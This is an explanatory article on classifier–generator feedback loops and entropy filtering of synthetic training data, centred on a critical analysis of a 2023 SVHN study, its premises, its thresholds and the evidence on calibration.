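# Feedback loops between a classifier and its own synthetic training data, and entropy filtering as a remedy

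## Classifiers, generators and synthetic training data

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. It learns from labeled examples. When these are scarce, developers can make more with a generator, a model that produces new samples resembling its training data, and add these synthetic samples to the classifier's training set. In some systems the classifier also shapes the generator or selects among its samples. This can create a feedback loop in which a weak classifier leads to poor samples, and training on them weakens the classifier further. One proposed remedy is an entropy filter, which discards generated samples when the classifier's uncertainty about them exceeds a threshold.

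### How a classifier learns

The last layer of a neural-network classifier puts out one score per class, also called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Any three scores would give positive numbers that add up to one. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the output has the form of a distribution but doesn't necessarily match the true class probabilities, and that networks tend to be overconfident.

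Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The standard loss is cross-entropy. For a sample with a single label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that label. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.408 if the label is the first class, and −ln 0.090, or about 2.41, if it is the third.

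The direction of each adjustment follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class i, which is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. If an image shows the first class but its label names the third, the derivatives are 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910, so a training step lowers the first class's score and raises the third's. The effect of a wrong label grows with the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

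### How a generator makes labelled samples

Generators come in several families. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and decompress images, and makes a new image by decompressing random numbers in a single pass. Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it over many small steps. Flow matching, a newer, related method, learns a velocity field that carries noise towards data, often in fewer steps.

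A sample needs a label to be useful for training a classifier, and a generator can supply one without a separate labelling step. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained each of their generators to take the class as an input, so every synthetic image came with a label. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion take a written prompt instead, and the class named in the prompt serves as the label. In both cases, the intended label is set before the image is generated, and nobody checks that the finished image matches it.

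A generative classifier is a single model that uses shared parameters to predict classes and to generate samples of a requested class. An error in those parameters can affect both the predictions and the samples.

### Why people add synthetic samples

Medical imaging has most of the motives for using synthetic data, because some conditions are rare, privacy rules are strict and annotation takes up experts' time. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies in this field. Across the studies that reported accuracy, adding synthetic images to real ones came with a median relative gain of 4.3%. Training on synthetic images alone generally did worse than training on real ones. The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low overall risk of bias, so the median gain suggests that adding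 synthetic images helps but is not a reliable estimate of how much. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) mentions another use, which is adding examples to classes that have too few.

A synthetic scan belongs to no patient, but it may still compromise privacy, because the generator learned from real patients and may leave traces of them in its output. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which teams look for such traces. In 2025 several teams identified, with more than 98% accuracy, which subset of the training data had been used to generate a diffusion model's images. In 2026 the teams had the harder task of determining whether a particular CT slice had been used to train a GAN, and those whose results are listed did no better than chance. Whether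 synthetic data protect patients thus seems to depend on the generator and on what an attacker wants to know.

Flipping, cropping or rotating real images also enlarges a training set, and takes less computation than generating new ones. A rotated dog is still a dog, so the label stays correct. This traditional augmentation is hard to beat for images. Kua and Song found that, given the same number of training steps, it also reached most of the largest gains they obtained from generated images. The case for a generator is stronger where no such safe edits exist. Deleting one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Graph Data Augmentation via Contrastive Generator Inversion (DCBA)*, Stolarski, Czuba and colleagues (2026) point out that even a small change to a graph, meaning a network of nodes and links, can remove a meaningful relation or add an implausible one. They instead fit a generator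 to the observed graph and sample new graphs from it.

### Semi-supervised learning and pseudo-labels

Labels are often scarce while raw inputs are plentiful. Semi-supervised learning trains on a small set of labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones. Its oldest technique is self-training, in which a classifier is fitted to the labelled examples, predicts a class for each unlabelled one, and is then trained on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as though they were real labels. Most current methods accept a pseudo-label only if the probability of the top class passes a threshold, such as 0.95. The known weakness of self-training is confirmation bias, which *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes as a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, after which its outputs get even worse.

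Pseudo-labelling resembles the loop between a classifier and its synthetic data, but its inputs are real and only the labels are guessed. A generated sample starts from a label fixed in advance, and the uncertainty is whether the input is a good imitation of real data. Evidence from pseudo-labelling therefore applies only partly to synthetic data.

### Low fidelity and wrong labels

A generated sample can have low fidelity, meaning it does not look much like real data, or it can be mislabelled, meaning its content does not match its intended label.

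The VAE in Kua and Song's experiments is a good example of low fidelity. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, its images were blurry. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 113.9, compared with at most 11.0 for the other three generators. A low-fidelity image can still have a correct label, as when a blurry picture of a ship is labelled "ship".

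In *Fake it till you make it* (2022), Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the class names of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. "Papillon" is a breed of toy spaniel in ImageNet but also the French word for butterfly, and the generator produced photorealistic butterflies, all of them mislabelled. Adding "toy spaniel" to the prompt largely fixed the problem without a filter. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports similar errors in another synthetic ImageNet, where "turnstile" produced pictures of the band Turnstile and "redbone", a breed of hound, produced pictures of people.

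Both defects can also occur in the same image, such as an unrealistic kitchen scene that is labeled as a dog but contains no dog. When Sariyildiz and colleagues used prompts that placed objects in randomly chosen scenes, some of the images were unrealistic and some were missing the object.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the defects as separable. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports on diffusion models trained with deliberately corrupted labels. As the share of wrong labels rose, a separately trained classifier assigned fewer of the generated images to the requested class. The paper attributes this mainly to a weaker link between image and label rather than a general decline in visual quality.

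However, good samples do not guarantee a good training set. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on images from thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. With class names as prompts, the newer generators made better-looking images, but classifiers trained on them performed worse. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of this to a lack of variety, because the newer models concentrate on a narrow, attractive style. Inspecting samples one at a time would not reveal this lack of variety.

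### Predictive entropy

Checking every generated sample by hand would defeat the purpose of generating them, so an automatic signal is attractive. Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the classifier's probabilities for one sample:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all classes, and a class with probability zero contributes nothing. With natural logarithms and ten classes, H ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 10 = 2.303, when all ten are equally likely. An even split between two classes gives ln 2 = 0.693, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325.

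Confidence is only the probability of the top class. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes.

| Probabilities over ten classes | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every class | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| 0.5 for one class, the rest even over nine | 0.5 | 1.792 |
| 0.5 for each of two classes | 0.5 | 0.693 |
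| 0.9 for one class, the rest even over nine | 0.9 | 0.545 |
| 0.9 for one class, 0.1 for another | 0.9 | 0.325 |

Confidence and entropy can rank predictions in opposite orders. A prediction with confidence 0.6 and the rest spread evenly over nine other classes has an entropy of 1.552, more than twice that of the fifty-fifty split, although its confidence is higher. It is also unclear which ranking is the better guide. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) argues that at a given level of confidence, a pseudo-label is more reliable when the leftover probability is spread evenly, because no single rival class then stands out. By that criterion, the fourth row of the table is more trustworthy than the fifth, but an entropy filter ranks the fifth higher.

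The formula for H also leaves out the intended label, so entropy measures how undecided the classifier is but not whether it agrees with the label. If a classifier gives "butterfly" a probability of 0.99 for one of those papillon images, the entropy is close to zero even though the sample is mislabelled.

Any use of entropy also depends on how reliable the classifier's probabilities are. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are right. In the example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. An overconfident classifier has low entropy even on many samples it gets wrong, so a fixed entropy threshold will let them through.

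### The argument for the entropy filter

*Generating High Fidelity Synthetic Data via Coreset selection and Entropic Regularization* (Pooladzandi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2023) makes a case for discarding uncertain samples that rests on four premises, which can fail independently. In Kua and Song's experiments, for example, the classifier has no influence on the generator, so bad samples could do harm (the second premise), but the harm could not feed back (the third).

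1. Uncertain predictions mark bad samples: where the classifier's predictive entropy is high, the generated sample tends to have low fidelity or a wrong label.
2. Bad samples lower accuracy: a classifier that trains on them does worse on real data than it would have done without them.
3. Lower accuracy worsens later samples: the weakened classifier leads the generator to produce, or the selection step to admit, more bad samples in the next round.
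4. Discarding uncertain samples stops this: removing every sample whose entropy exceeds a threshold breaks the cycle.

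## The 2023 study that described the loop

Pooladzandi and colleagues proposed that uncertain predictions and poor samples can reinforce each other, and their argument for the entropy filter rests on the four premises above. They first presented the work in 2022 at a workshop on synthetic data at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to enlarge a small labelled training set without hand-designed edits such as rotations. Their method draws labelled images from a generative classifier, discards those with high entropy, and continues to train the same model on the rest.

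The 2023 study tested entropy filtering on one dataset. Adding unfiltered synthetic samples lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and adding filtered ones raised it by nearly two. The study attributed the drop to a feedback loop, but the synthetic samples were drawn only once, so the experiment could not show whether one round of bad samples made the next round worse.

### One model for both tasks

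The model comes from Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Latent Space Energy-Based Model of Symbol-Vector Coupling*. It treats an image as the end of a chain:

label y → latent code z → image x

The latent code is a list of numbers, much shorter than the list of pixels, that summarises the image. The label affects the image only through the code, so the joint probability of all three has two factors:

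p(y, z, x) = p(y, z) p(x | z)

The first factor is the joint prior over labels and codes:

p(y, z) = exp(F(z)[y]) p₀(z) / Z

Here F is a small neural network that takes a code and outputs one score per class, and F(z)[y] is the score for class y. The distribution p₀ is a standard Gaussian, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is an energy-based model, which assigns a number called the energy (here the negative of the score) to every combination of label and code and makes combinations with lower energy more probable. In an ordinary VAE the codes would follow the Gaussian, but here F shifts probability towards codes that score highly for some class. *Learning Latent Energy-Based Models via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics* (2025) also combines a decoder with an energy-based prior over its codes.

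The latent classifier follows from the joint prior. For a fixed code z, the Gaussian and the constant Z are the same for every class and cancel, so the class probabilities p(y | z) are the softmax of the scores F(z).

The same scores therefore determine both the class the model predicts for a code and the codes it generates for a class, so a feedback loop is plausible. Suppose F wrongly gives the codes of some badly written fours a high score for "nine". The model will classify those fours as nines and will also tend to generate them when asked for a nine.

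Two larger networks connect codes to images. The decoder turns a code into an image, with a little Gaussian noise added. The encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given image. To classify a real photograph, the model encodes it and applies the latent classifier to the resulting code.

All three networks train together. On unlabelled images, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce the input, as in a VAE, while F learns to make the codes of real images more probable than codes sampled from its own prior. On labelled images, the cross-entropy loss adjusts both F and the encoder.

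### From a label to a filtered sample

To generate a sample of class y, the model starts from a random Gaussian code and improves it by Langevin dynamics, a procedure that takes small steps towards higher probability and adds noise at each one:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + s ∇(F(zₜ)[y] − ‖zₜ‖²/2) + √(2s) εₜ

The step size is s, and εₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first term in the brackets moves the code towards a higher score for the requested class, and the second pulls it back towards zero, where the Gaussian is densest. The noise keeps the samples varied. Pooladzandi and colleagues ran 60 such steps per sample.

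The filter then computes H(z), the predictive entropy of the latent classifier at the final code, and keeps the code only if H(z) is below a threshold τ. The decoder turns the remaining codes into images, which enter the training set labeled with the requested class.

The published entropy formula has p(z | y) where it should have p(y | z), although the sentence below it correctly describes the entropy of the softmax scores. The phrase "filtering samples with low entropy" in the introduction can also confuse readers, because it sounds as if those samples are removed. In the later definitions and the algorithm, they are kept.

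The filter acts before the decoder produces an image, so a sample passes if its code is unambiguous, even if the decoder turns that code into a blur. The filter can catch bad images only to the extent that they come from codes the latent classifier is unsure about. As evidence that they often do, Pooladzandi and colleagues printed generated nines in order of entropy, and the nines with higher entropy look worse. They also printed a grid of samples in which a "one" is malformed and a "seven" is a different digit. They did not support these pictures with a fidelity score or human ratings.

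### Choosing a subset with CRAIG

A generator can supply any number of samples, and training on all of them is expensive. The study therefore adds a second selection step, CRAIG, which Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, had developed for real data. A coreset is a small weighted subset that can stand in for a large dataset. CRAIG looks for the smallest subset S of the full dataset V, with a weight γⱼ for each chosen example, such that

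‖ Σ ∇fᵢ(w) − Σ γⱼ ∇fⱼ(w) ‖ ≤ ε

for all parameter values w. The first sum runs over V and the second over S, and fᵢ is the loss on example i. In other words, a training step on the weighted subset should point in nearly the same direction as a step on everything.

Finding the best subset exactly is infeasible, so CRAIG builds one greedily, each time adding the example that most reduces the total distance between each example's gradient and the nearest chosen gradient. The weight of a chosen example is the number of examples closest to it. For a softmax classifier, CRAIG requires only the differences p − y at the last layer, so it avoids a full backward pass.

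Mirzasoleiman and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones of the same size. On Covtype, a dataset of 581,012 points, a simple classifier trained on a 10% CRAIG subset reached about the same test error as one trained on all the training data, and did so roughly three times faster. Training on a random 10% did not reduce the loss as much.

Pooladzandi and colleagues add that CRAIG rejects noisy and even poisoned samples, but it is unclear why it would do so reliably. CRAIG selects a subset to match the gradient of whatever set it is given. If a tenth of that set is mislabelled, a faithful subset must also reproduce that tenth's contribution to the gradient. In this method, the entropy filter is mainly responsible for removing bad samples.

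### The experiment

The test used SVHN, a dataset of small colour photographs of house numbers, and the task was to name the central digit. The model had 1,000 labelled images and 64,932 unlabelled ones. For comparison, Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a network on 1,000 labelled SVHN images alone, and it got 20.5% of the test images wrong. With all 73,257 labels, the error was 3.05%.

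Training ran for 1,200,000 steps. At step 600,000, Pooladzandi and colleagues drew L codes, split equally among the digits, and applied the filter with τ = 10⁻⁶. In the runs with CRAIG, they kept 10% of the filtered samples and chose a new 10% every 10,000 steps. Each training step used batches of 100 labelled, 100 unlabelled and 100 synthetic images. They gave the synthetic images less influence than the real labelled ones by using a smaller step size or a weight of 0.1 in the loss.

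The 2023 study used grid search to set the threshold, which means trying a range of values and keeping the best. It doesn't list the other values or identify the data used to compare them. If the test images were used, the reported accuracies will be somewhat too high.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with a reported spread of ±0.1 for every result. L is the number of samples drawn before filtering, and a dash means the study reports no such run.

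| Method | L = 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.0 | 88.1 | – | – | – |
| Entropy filter | – | 93.5 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Filter and CRAIG | – | 93.0 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Filter, CRAIG and pseudo-labels | – | – | 94.5 | – | – |

Ten thousand unfiltered samples raised the error rate from 8.0% to 11.9%. With the filter, the same number of draws lowered it to 6.5%, and 40,000 draws lowered it to 6.2%. The effect is large relative to the reported spread and is the strongest evidence in the study.

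The evidence for CRAIG is much weaker. Pooladzandi and colleagues report that it brought a significant improvement at 10,000 samples, but their table shows lower accuracy with CRAIG (93.0%) than without it (93.5%). Accuracy is also lower with CRAIG at 40,000 samples. The CRAIG runs with 100,000 and 200,000 samples did slightly better, but there are no runs of those sizes without CRAIG to compare them with. CRAIG did come within half a point of the filter's accuracy with a tenth of the samples.

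The 2023 study reached its best result, 94.5%, by also giving pseudo-labels to real unlabelled photographs, accepting only those on which the latent classifier's entropy was below 10⁻⁶. This added one point. The study reports no run that used pseudo-labels without synthetic images, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 94.5% depended on synthetic data.

The baseline's score, 92.0 ± 0.1, is exactly what Pang and colleagues had reported for the parent model after about 400,000 steps. The 2023 study describes the baseline as a model trained for the comparison, and the match may be a coincidence. If the number came from the earlier paper, the augmented runs had three times as many steps as the baseline. The extra steps might not have helped much, because Pang and colleagues trained until their model had converged. Still, the gain of 1.5 to 1.8 points over the baseline would then be less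 certain than the gap between filtered and unfiltered samples.

### Methods that scored higher

An appendix compares the result with those of eight earlier methods. The full method did far better than the other likelihood-based models, the best of which reached 82.4%, and slightly better than TripleGAN, which reached 94.2%. Three methods scored higher: the Π-model with 94.6%, BadGAN with 95.6% and virtual adversarial training (VAT) with 96.3%.

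The Π-model, which Laine and Aila introduced, penalises a network for giving different predictions for the same image under random noise. VAT looks for the small change to an image that alters the prediction most, and trains the network to keep its prediction stable under that change. None of the three methods adds generated images labelled as digits.

Pooladzandi and colleagues point out that their method needs no knowledge of images, and argue that all the competitors rely on explicit image transformations. The second claim is wrong for at least two of them. The 94.6% for the Π-model matches the result Laine and Aila obtained without augmentation, and they reached 95.2% with augmentation. The BadGAN paper, *Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN* (2017), compares only methods without data augmentation and reports an error of 4.25% for its own, or 95.75% accuracy. *Virtual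 Adversarial Training* (2017) reports 95.7% without image augmentation and 96.1% with it. A filtered generator was thus a workable way to raise accuracy on this benchmark, but it was more complicated than the Π-model or VAT and no more accurate.

BadGAN also complicates the second premise, that bad samples lower accuracy. Its generator deliberately makes samples that fall outside the real data, and the classifier learns to put them in an extra class called "generated". This pushes the boundaries between digits into regions that contain no real images. The poor samples raised accuracy because they were labeled correctly. In the 2023 method, a malformed seven may do harm largely because it is labeled "seven".

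### What a threshold of 10⁻⁶ demands

With ten classes, entropy can be as high as 2.303, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ is extremely strict. Let δ be the probability that the latent classifier leaves for all classes other than the top one. When δ is small, the entropy is approximately

- δ (1 + ln(1/δ)) if a single rival class has all of it, and
- δ (1 + ln(9/δ)) if nine rivals share it equally.

Setting these equal to 10⁻⁶ gives δ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ in the first case and 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ in the second. A sample passes only if the latent classifier assigns all other digits combined no more than about one part in twenty million of the probability. A prediction with confidence 0.9999 fails because its entropy is about 0.001, a thousand times the threshold. *MTSSL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual confidence threshold for pseudo-labels as 0.95, which allows the other classes a million times as much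 probability.

To pass the threshold, the top class's score must exceed that of a single serious rival by about 16.7, or those of nine equal rivals by about 19. A useful number of samples still passed, which suggests that the latent classifier was extremely confident about many of its own codes. This is not very surprising, since the sampler looks for codes with a high score for the requested class. The threshold is therefore better understood as a cut-off in a ranking than as a 99.999995% probability that a passing sample is right.

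Training on such samples should barely change the latent classifier. When the top class is also the intended label, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is −δ, or about −5 × 10⁻⁸. For a sample with confidence 0.99, it is −0.01. Even if all 40,000 draws had passed the filter, their derivatives would add up to about −0.002, a fifth of the derivative for one sample with confidence 0.99.

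The exception would be a code that the latent classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the intended label. Like the papillon images, it would pass the filter, and the derivative for the intended label would be close to −1. One such code would outweigh millions of correct ones, but the sampler makes such codes unlikely by raising the score of the requested class.

Yet accuracy rose by 1.5 points or more. The study does not discuss why, but the algorithm suggests an explanation, though this is an inference that has not been tested directly. After a synthetic code passes the filter, the model decodes it into an image, encodes that image, and computes the loss on the new code. There would be almost nothing to learn if the encoder recovered the original code exactly, but when the new code is different, the latent classifier may be unsure or wrong about it, and the loss can be large.

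Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that encoders do miss in this way. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured digit with ordinary VAEs, the image drifted. They attribute this to training, which constrains the encoder only on the training images and not on much of what the decoder can produce. When they trained the encoder to map generated images back to their codes, a classifier that used those codes became more resistant to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to mislead a model.

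Something similar may have happened on SVHN. The filter would supply codes that the model classifies as sevens with high confidence, the decoder would turn them into varied images, and the loss would train the encoder to recognise those images as sevens. Since the encoder also processes real photographs, this training could also help it recognise sevens in the test set. The latent classifier also kept changing during the remaining 600,000 steps, so some codes that it classified with high confidence at step 600,000 may have become informative later. Measuring the entropy of the re-encoded samples right after selection would help distinguish the two explanations.

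Re-encoding also affects how the filter is defined. In their theoretical discussion, Pooladzandi and colleagues describe the threshold as a limit on the entropy of the prediction for the finished image, but their algorithm applies it to the original code. If re-encoding changes the code, these are two different filters, and the one in the discussion would be more likely to catch a blurred image.

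### The threshold as a temperature

In the same discussion, Pooladzandi and colleagues propose a way to do without the threshold. They add a temperature T to the sampler's noise term, which becomes √(2Ts) εₜ. Setting T = 1 gives the sampler described earlier. At a high temperature the noise dominates and the code moves at random, while near zero the code simply climbs towards higher probability. They argue that this climb raises the score of the requested class and so lowers the entropy, which means one could lower T instead of discarding samples. The whole path from label to predicted label would then be differentiable, and the augmentation could become another term in the training objective. They report no experiment with this version.

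The equivalence does not hold in general. Raising the score of one class lowers the entropy only if it increases that class's lead over the others. For example, scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, and so the same entropy, as scores of 2, 1 and 0. The climb also stops at the most probable code for the class, where the pull of the score balances the pull towards zero, and the entropy there may still be above the threshold.

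In a small example, the code is a single number z, and two classes have scores 2z and −2z. If the sampler runs long enough, codes for the first class follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance T. An entropy below 10⁻⁶ requires z to be above about 4.17. Lowering T from 1 to 0.25 cuts the share of samples that qualify from around 1.5% to about seven in a million, because the samples cluster more tightly around 2. With scores of 3z and −3z, the most probable code is z = 3, where the entropy is already below 10⁻⁶, and the same cooling raises the share that qualifies from about 59% to 67%. Whether a lower temperature can replace the filter therefore depends on how strongly the scores separate the classes.

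A sampler that stops after 60 steps may not reach these distributions. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026), which also uses a short run of Langevin steps and tunes the noise separately, describes its sampler as "efficient but biased". In practice, the temperature would be another setting to tune, and lowering it would also make the samples less varied.

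### The evidence for a loop

Pooladzandi and colleagues describe the loop in one sentence of the study's conclusion, suggesting that training on high-entropy samples may confuse the model as a classifier and that its uncertain predictions then make the generated samples worse. This could well happen, because F is both the classifier and the prior. Training on malformed sevens changes F, which determines what the next sevens look like.

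The published algorithm, however, draws the labelled synthetic set only once, at step 600,000, and CRAIG then reselects from that same pool, so no newly generated labelled images entered the training set after that step, however much F deteriorated. A narrower loop may have operated inside the model, because F also draws codes from its own prior at every step for its unsupervised training, and damage to F would affect those codes. Detecting either loop would have required measuring sample quality at several points in training, and the paper reports no such measurement.

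A simpler explanation can account for the drop from 92.0% to 88.1%. Some of the 10,000 images had the wrong label or no recognisable digit, and the model trained on them for 600,000 steps. That would support the second premise, that bad samples lower accuracy, but it doesn't require the third, so the loop is the authors' interpretation of the drop.

The study also does not give the filter's acceptance rate, so the filtered run at L = 10,000 may have used 9,000 distinct images or 200. The filtered and unfiltered runs therefore differ in the number of images as well as in their quality, and only a run on a random subset of the same size as the filtered set could separate the two effects. The number of images alone probably does not explain the difference of 5.4 points, because each step uses 100 synthetic images whatever the size of the pool. A smaller pool repeats images more often but leaves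 the overall weight of the synthetic data unchanged. It is less clear that the unfiltered run gave synthetic images the same reduced weight as the filtered runs. If it gave them full weight, that could explain some of the drop.

The result also comes from a single dataset and a small generator, whose decoder has only four layers. A higher-fidelity generator would give the filter less to remove. Training a classifier together with a generator also doesn't necessarily make the classifier worse. In *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (2023), a diffusion model and a semi-supervised classifier each improved the other, and together they improved on earlier results in both classification and image generation.

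## Does high entropy mark a bad sample?

Pooladzandi and colleagues sorted samples of the digit nine by entropy, and the results suggest that uncertain predictions go with poor samples, at least for one digit in one model. For a filter to work, most good samples must also have low entropy, and most bad samples must have high entropy. The filter is correct in two of the four possible cases, when it keeps a good sample with low entropy or removes a bad one with high entropy.

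| | Good sample | Bad sample |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy: discarded | A genuine four that looks a little like a nine (wrongly discarded) | A smudge that could be several digits (rightly discarded) |
| Low entropy: kept | A clear seven labelled "seven" (rightly kept) | A clear one labelled "seven" (wrongly kept) |

The four that resembles a nine is a hard sample, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that confidence filters may discard useful samples like it when the classifier is poorly calibrated. The clear digit one labelled "seven" is a greater problem for the first premise, because the filter lets it into the training set with the wrong label.

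### How much separation a filter needs

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 samples, 100 of them mislabelled, and the filter keeps 720 (80%) of the 900 good ones. If it also keeps 20% of the mislabelled ones, 2.7% of the 740 remaining samples are mislabelled. If it keeps 70%, the share is 8.9%, hardly better than the original 10%, and the filter has discarded 180 good samples to remove 30 bad ones. If it keeps 90%, the share rises to 11.1%, so filtering has made the training set worse.

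The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a bad sample after filtering = odds before × (pass rate of bad samples / pass rate of good samples)

In the favourable case, the ratio of the bad samples' pass rate to the good samples' is 0.2/0.8, so the odds that a sample is bad fall from 1:9 to 1:36. A stricter threshold makes the kept set cleaner only if it lowers this ratio. If bad samples are as likely as good ones to have low entropy, a stricter threshold just leaves fewer samples.

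Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured such pass rates for two other filters in *CNS-Bench*. They generated ImageNet-style pictures with added snow, fog and other changes, and had people mark the ones that no longer showed the requested class. A filter based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, removed 90% of these bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which combined four measures of similarity, two to the text and two to the unchanged image, removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good. Applied to the 1,000 samples above, the CLIP filter would leave 586 samples with 1.7% mislabelled, and the combined filter would leave 804 with 1.5% mislabelled.

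Neither filter uses entropy. Dünkel and colleagues deliberately kept ImageNet-trained classifiers out of the filter because they wanted to test such classifiers on the images. They could test the first premise directly by computing an ordinary classifier's entropy on each of their marked images and comparing the two pass rates, but they do not report such a test.

*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) studied simple synthetic images in which certain features must agree. Even classifiers trained to recognise violations were right only 60% to 80% of the time. Entropy filtering relies on a classifier trained for a different task, so there is little reason to expect it to detect these faults more accurately.

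### Faults that entropy does not register

Entropy reflects only how hard it is for the classifier to choose between its classes. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on photographs of hands in four classes, the palm or the back of a left or right hand. Some generated hands had two thumbs, which put them halfway between the back of a left hand and the back of a right hand. Others had five fingers and no thumb, a fault unrelated to the differences between the classes. A classifier for these four classes would probably be uncertain about the two-thumbed hands, but it could easily be confident about the thumbless ones. This is an inference, because the paper does not report entropies.

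An entropy filter can also miss wrong labels, because entropy doesn't depend on the intended label. As the classifier gets better at recognising 1s, its prediction for a clear 1 labelled "7" has lower entropy, so the filter is less likely to catch the error. Some filters therefore also compare the predicted class with the intended label. The filter of Pooladzandi and colleagues also misses any fault that the decoder adds, because it tests only the latent code.

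The first premise is plausible, and the Inception Score, a standard measure of generators, relies on something like it. The score is high when a classifier's predictions have low entropy on each generated image and are spread evenly over the classes. Triaridis and colleagues use it as a rough indicator of malformed images, because pictures that belong to no valid class should reduce the classifier's confidence. That may well hold on average over thousands of images, but a filter accepts or rejects each image separately, so it needs a much tighter link between entropy and quality.

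### Why confident predictions can be wrong

An odd image can get a very confident prediction if it has large features in a familiar direction. The last layer of a typical classifier computes its scores as weighted sums of features, so an input with unusually large features can have unusually large scores. Ignoring constant terms, doubling every feature turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, and the entropy drops from 0.83 to 0.44. At ten times the original features, the entropy is about 0.0005. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the input resembles the training data.

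Generated images differ from the photographs classifiers usually train on. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, assigned the requested class to 68% of images from Stable Diffusion, and to 74% after they fitted the generator's text inputs to ImageNet photographs. Some of the remaining disagreements must come from mislabelled images and others from the classifier's mistakes. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), an older network placed the right class among its top three for about 83% of real cat and dog pictures but only 15% of synthetic ones. Neither result shows how well the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy on the synthetic images.

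The best recent evidence on calibration comes from real photographs that have been altered or come from a new source, so it applies to generated images only by analogy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six networks on ImageNet and 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. The three older networks were overconfident, and became extremely so as the images moved further from the training data. The three newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and their calibration improved as corruption increased, because the shift towards overconfidence partly cancelled their initial underconfidence. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore tend to let too many errors through with an older network, and might discard many good samples with a newer one.

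Recalibrating the classifier on real images, the obvious repair, can make its calibration worse on images unlike them. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. For ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, it cut the expected calibration error on ordinary ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, another of the newer networks, it increased the error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption. A constant fitted to real photographs might be similarly wrong for samples from a weak generator.

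Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from satellite images to mammograms, to find methods that improve calibration when images differ from the training data. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model helped, and so did averaging several classifiers. For single classifiers, adding a few unrelated images to the data used for recalibration helped most. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on ordinary ones.

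Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good filter, though, because filtering depends on whether bad samples have higher entropy than good ones. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the entropies but not their order, so it has the same effect as changing the threshold. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. An overconfident classifier can still rank samples well, and a threshold set by trial and error, as in the 2023 study, can make up for some of the overconfidence, but not for bad samples that rank among the most certain.

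### When the classifier steers the generator

Confident errors are especially likely when the generator optimizes for the classifier's confidence. In classifier guidance, a common way to make a diffusion model produce a chosen class, each denoising step shifts the image in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for that class. The shift may add the right object, but it may also add other features the classifier associates with the label.

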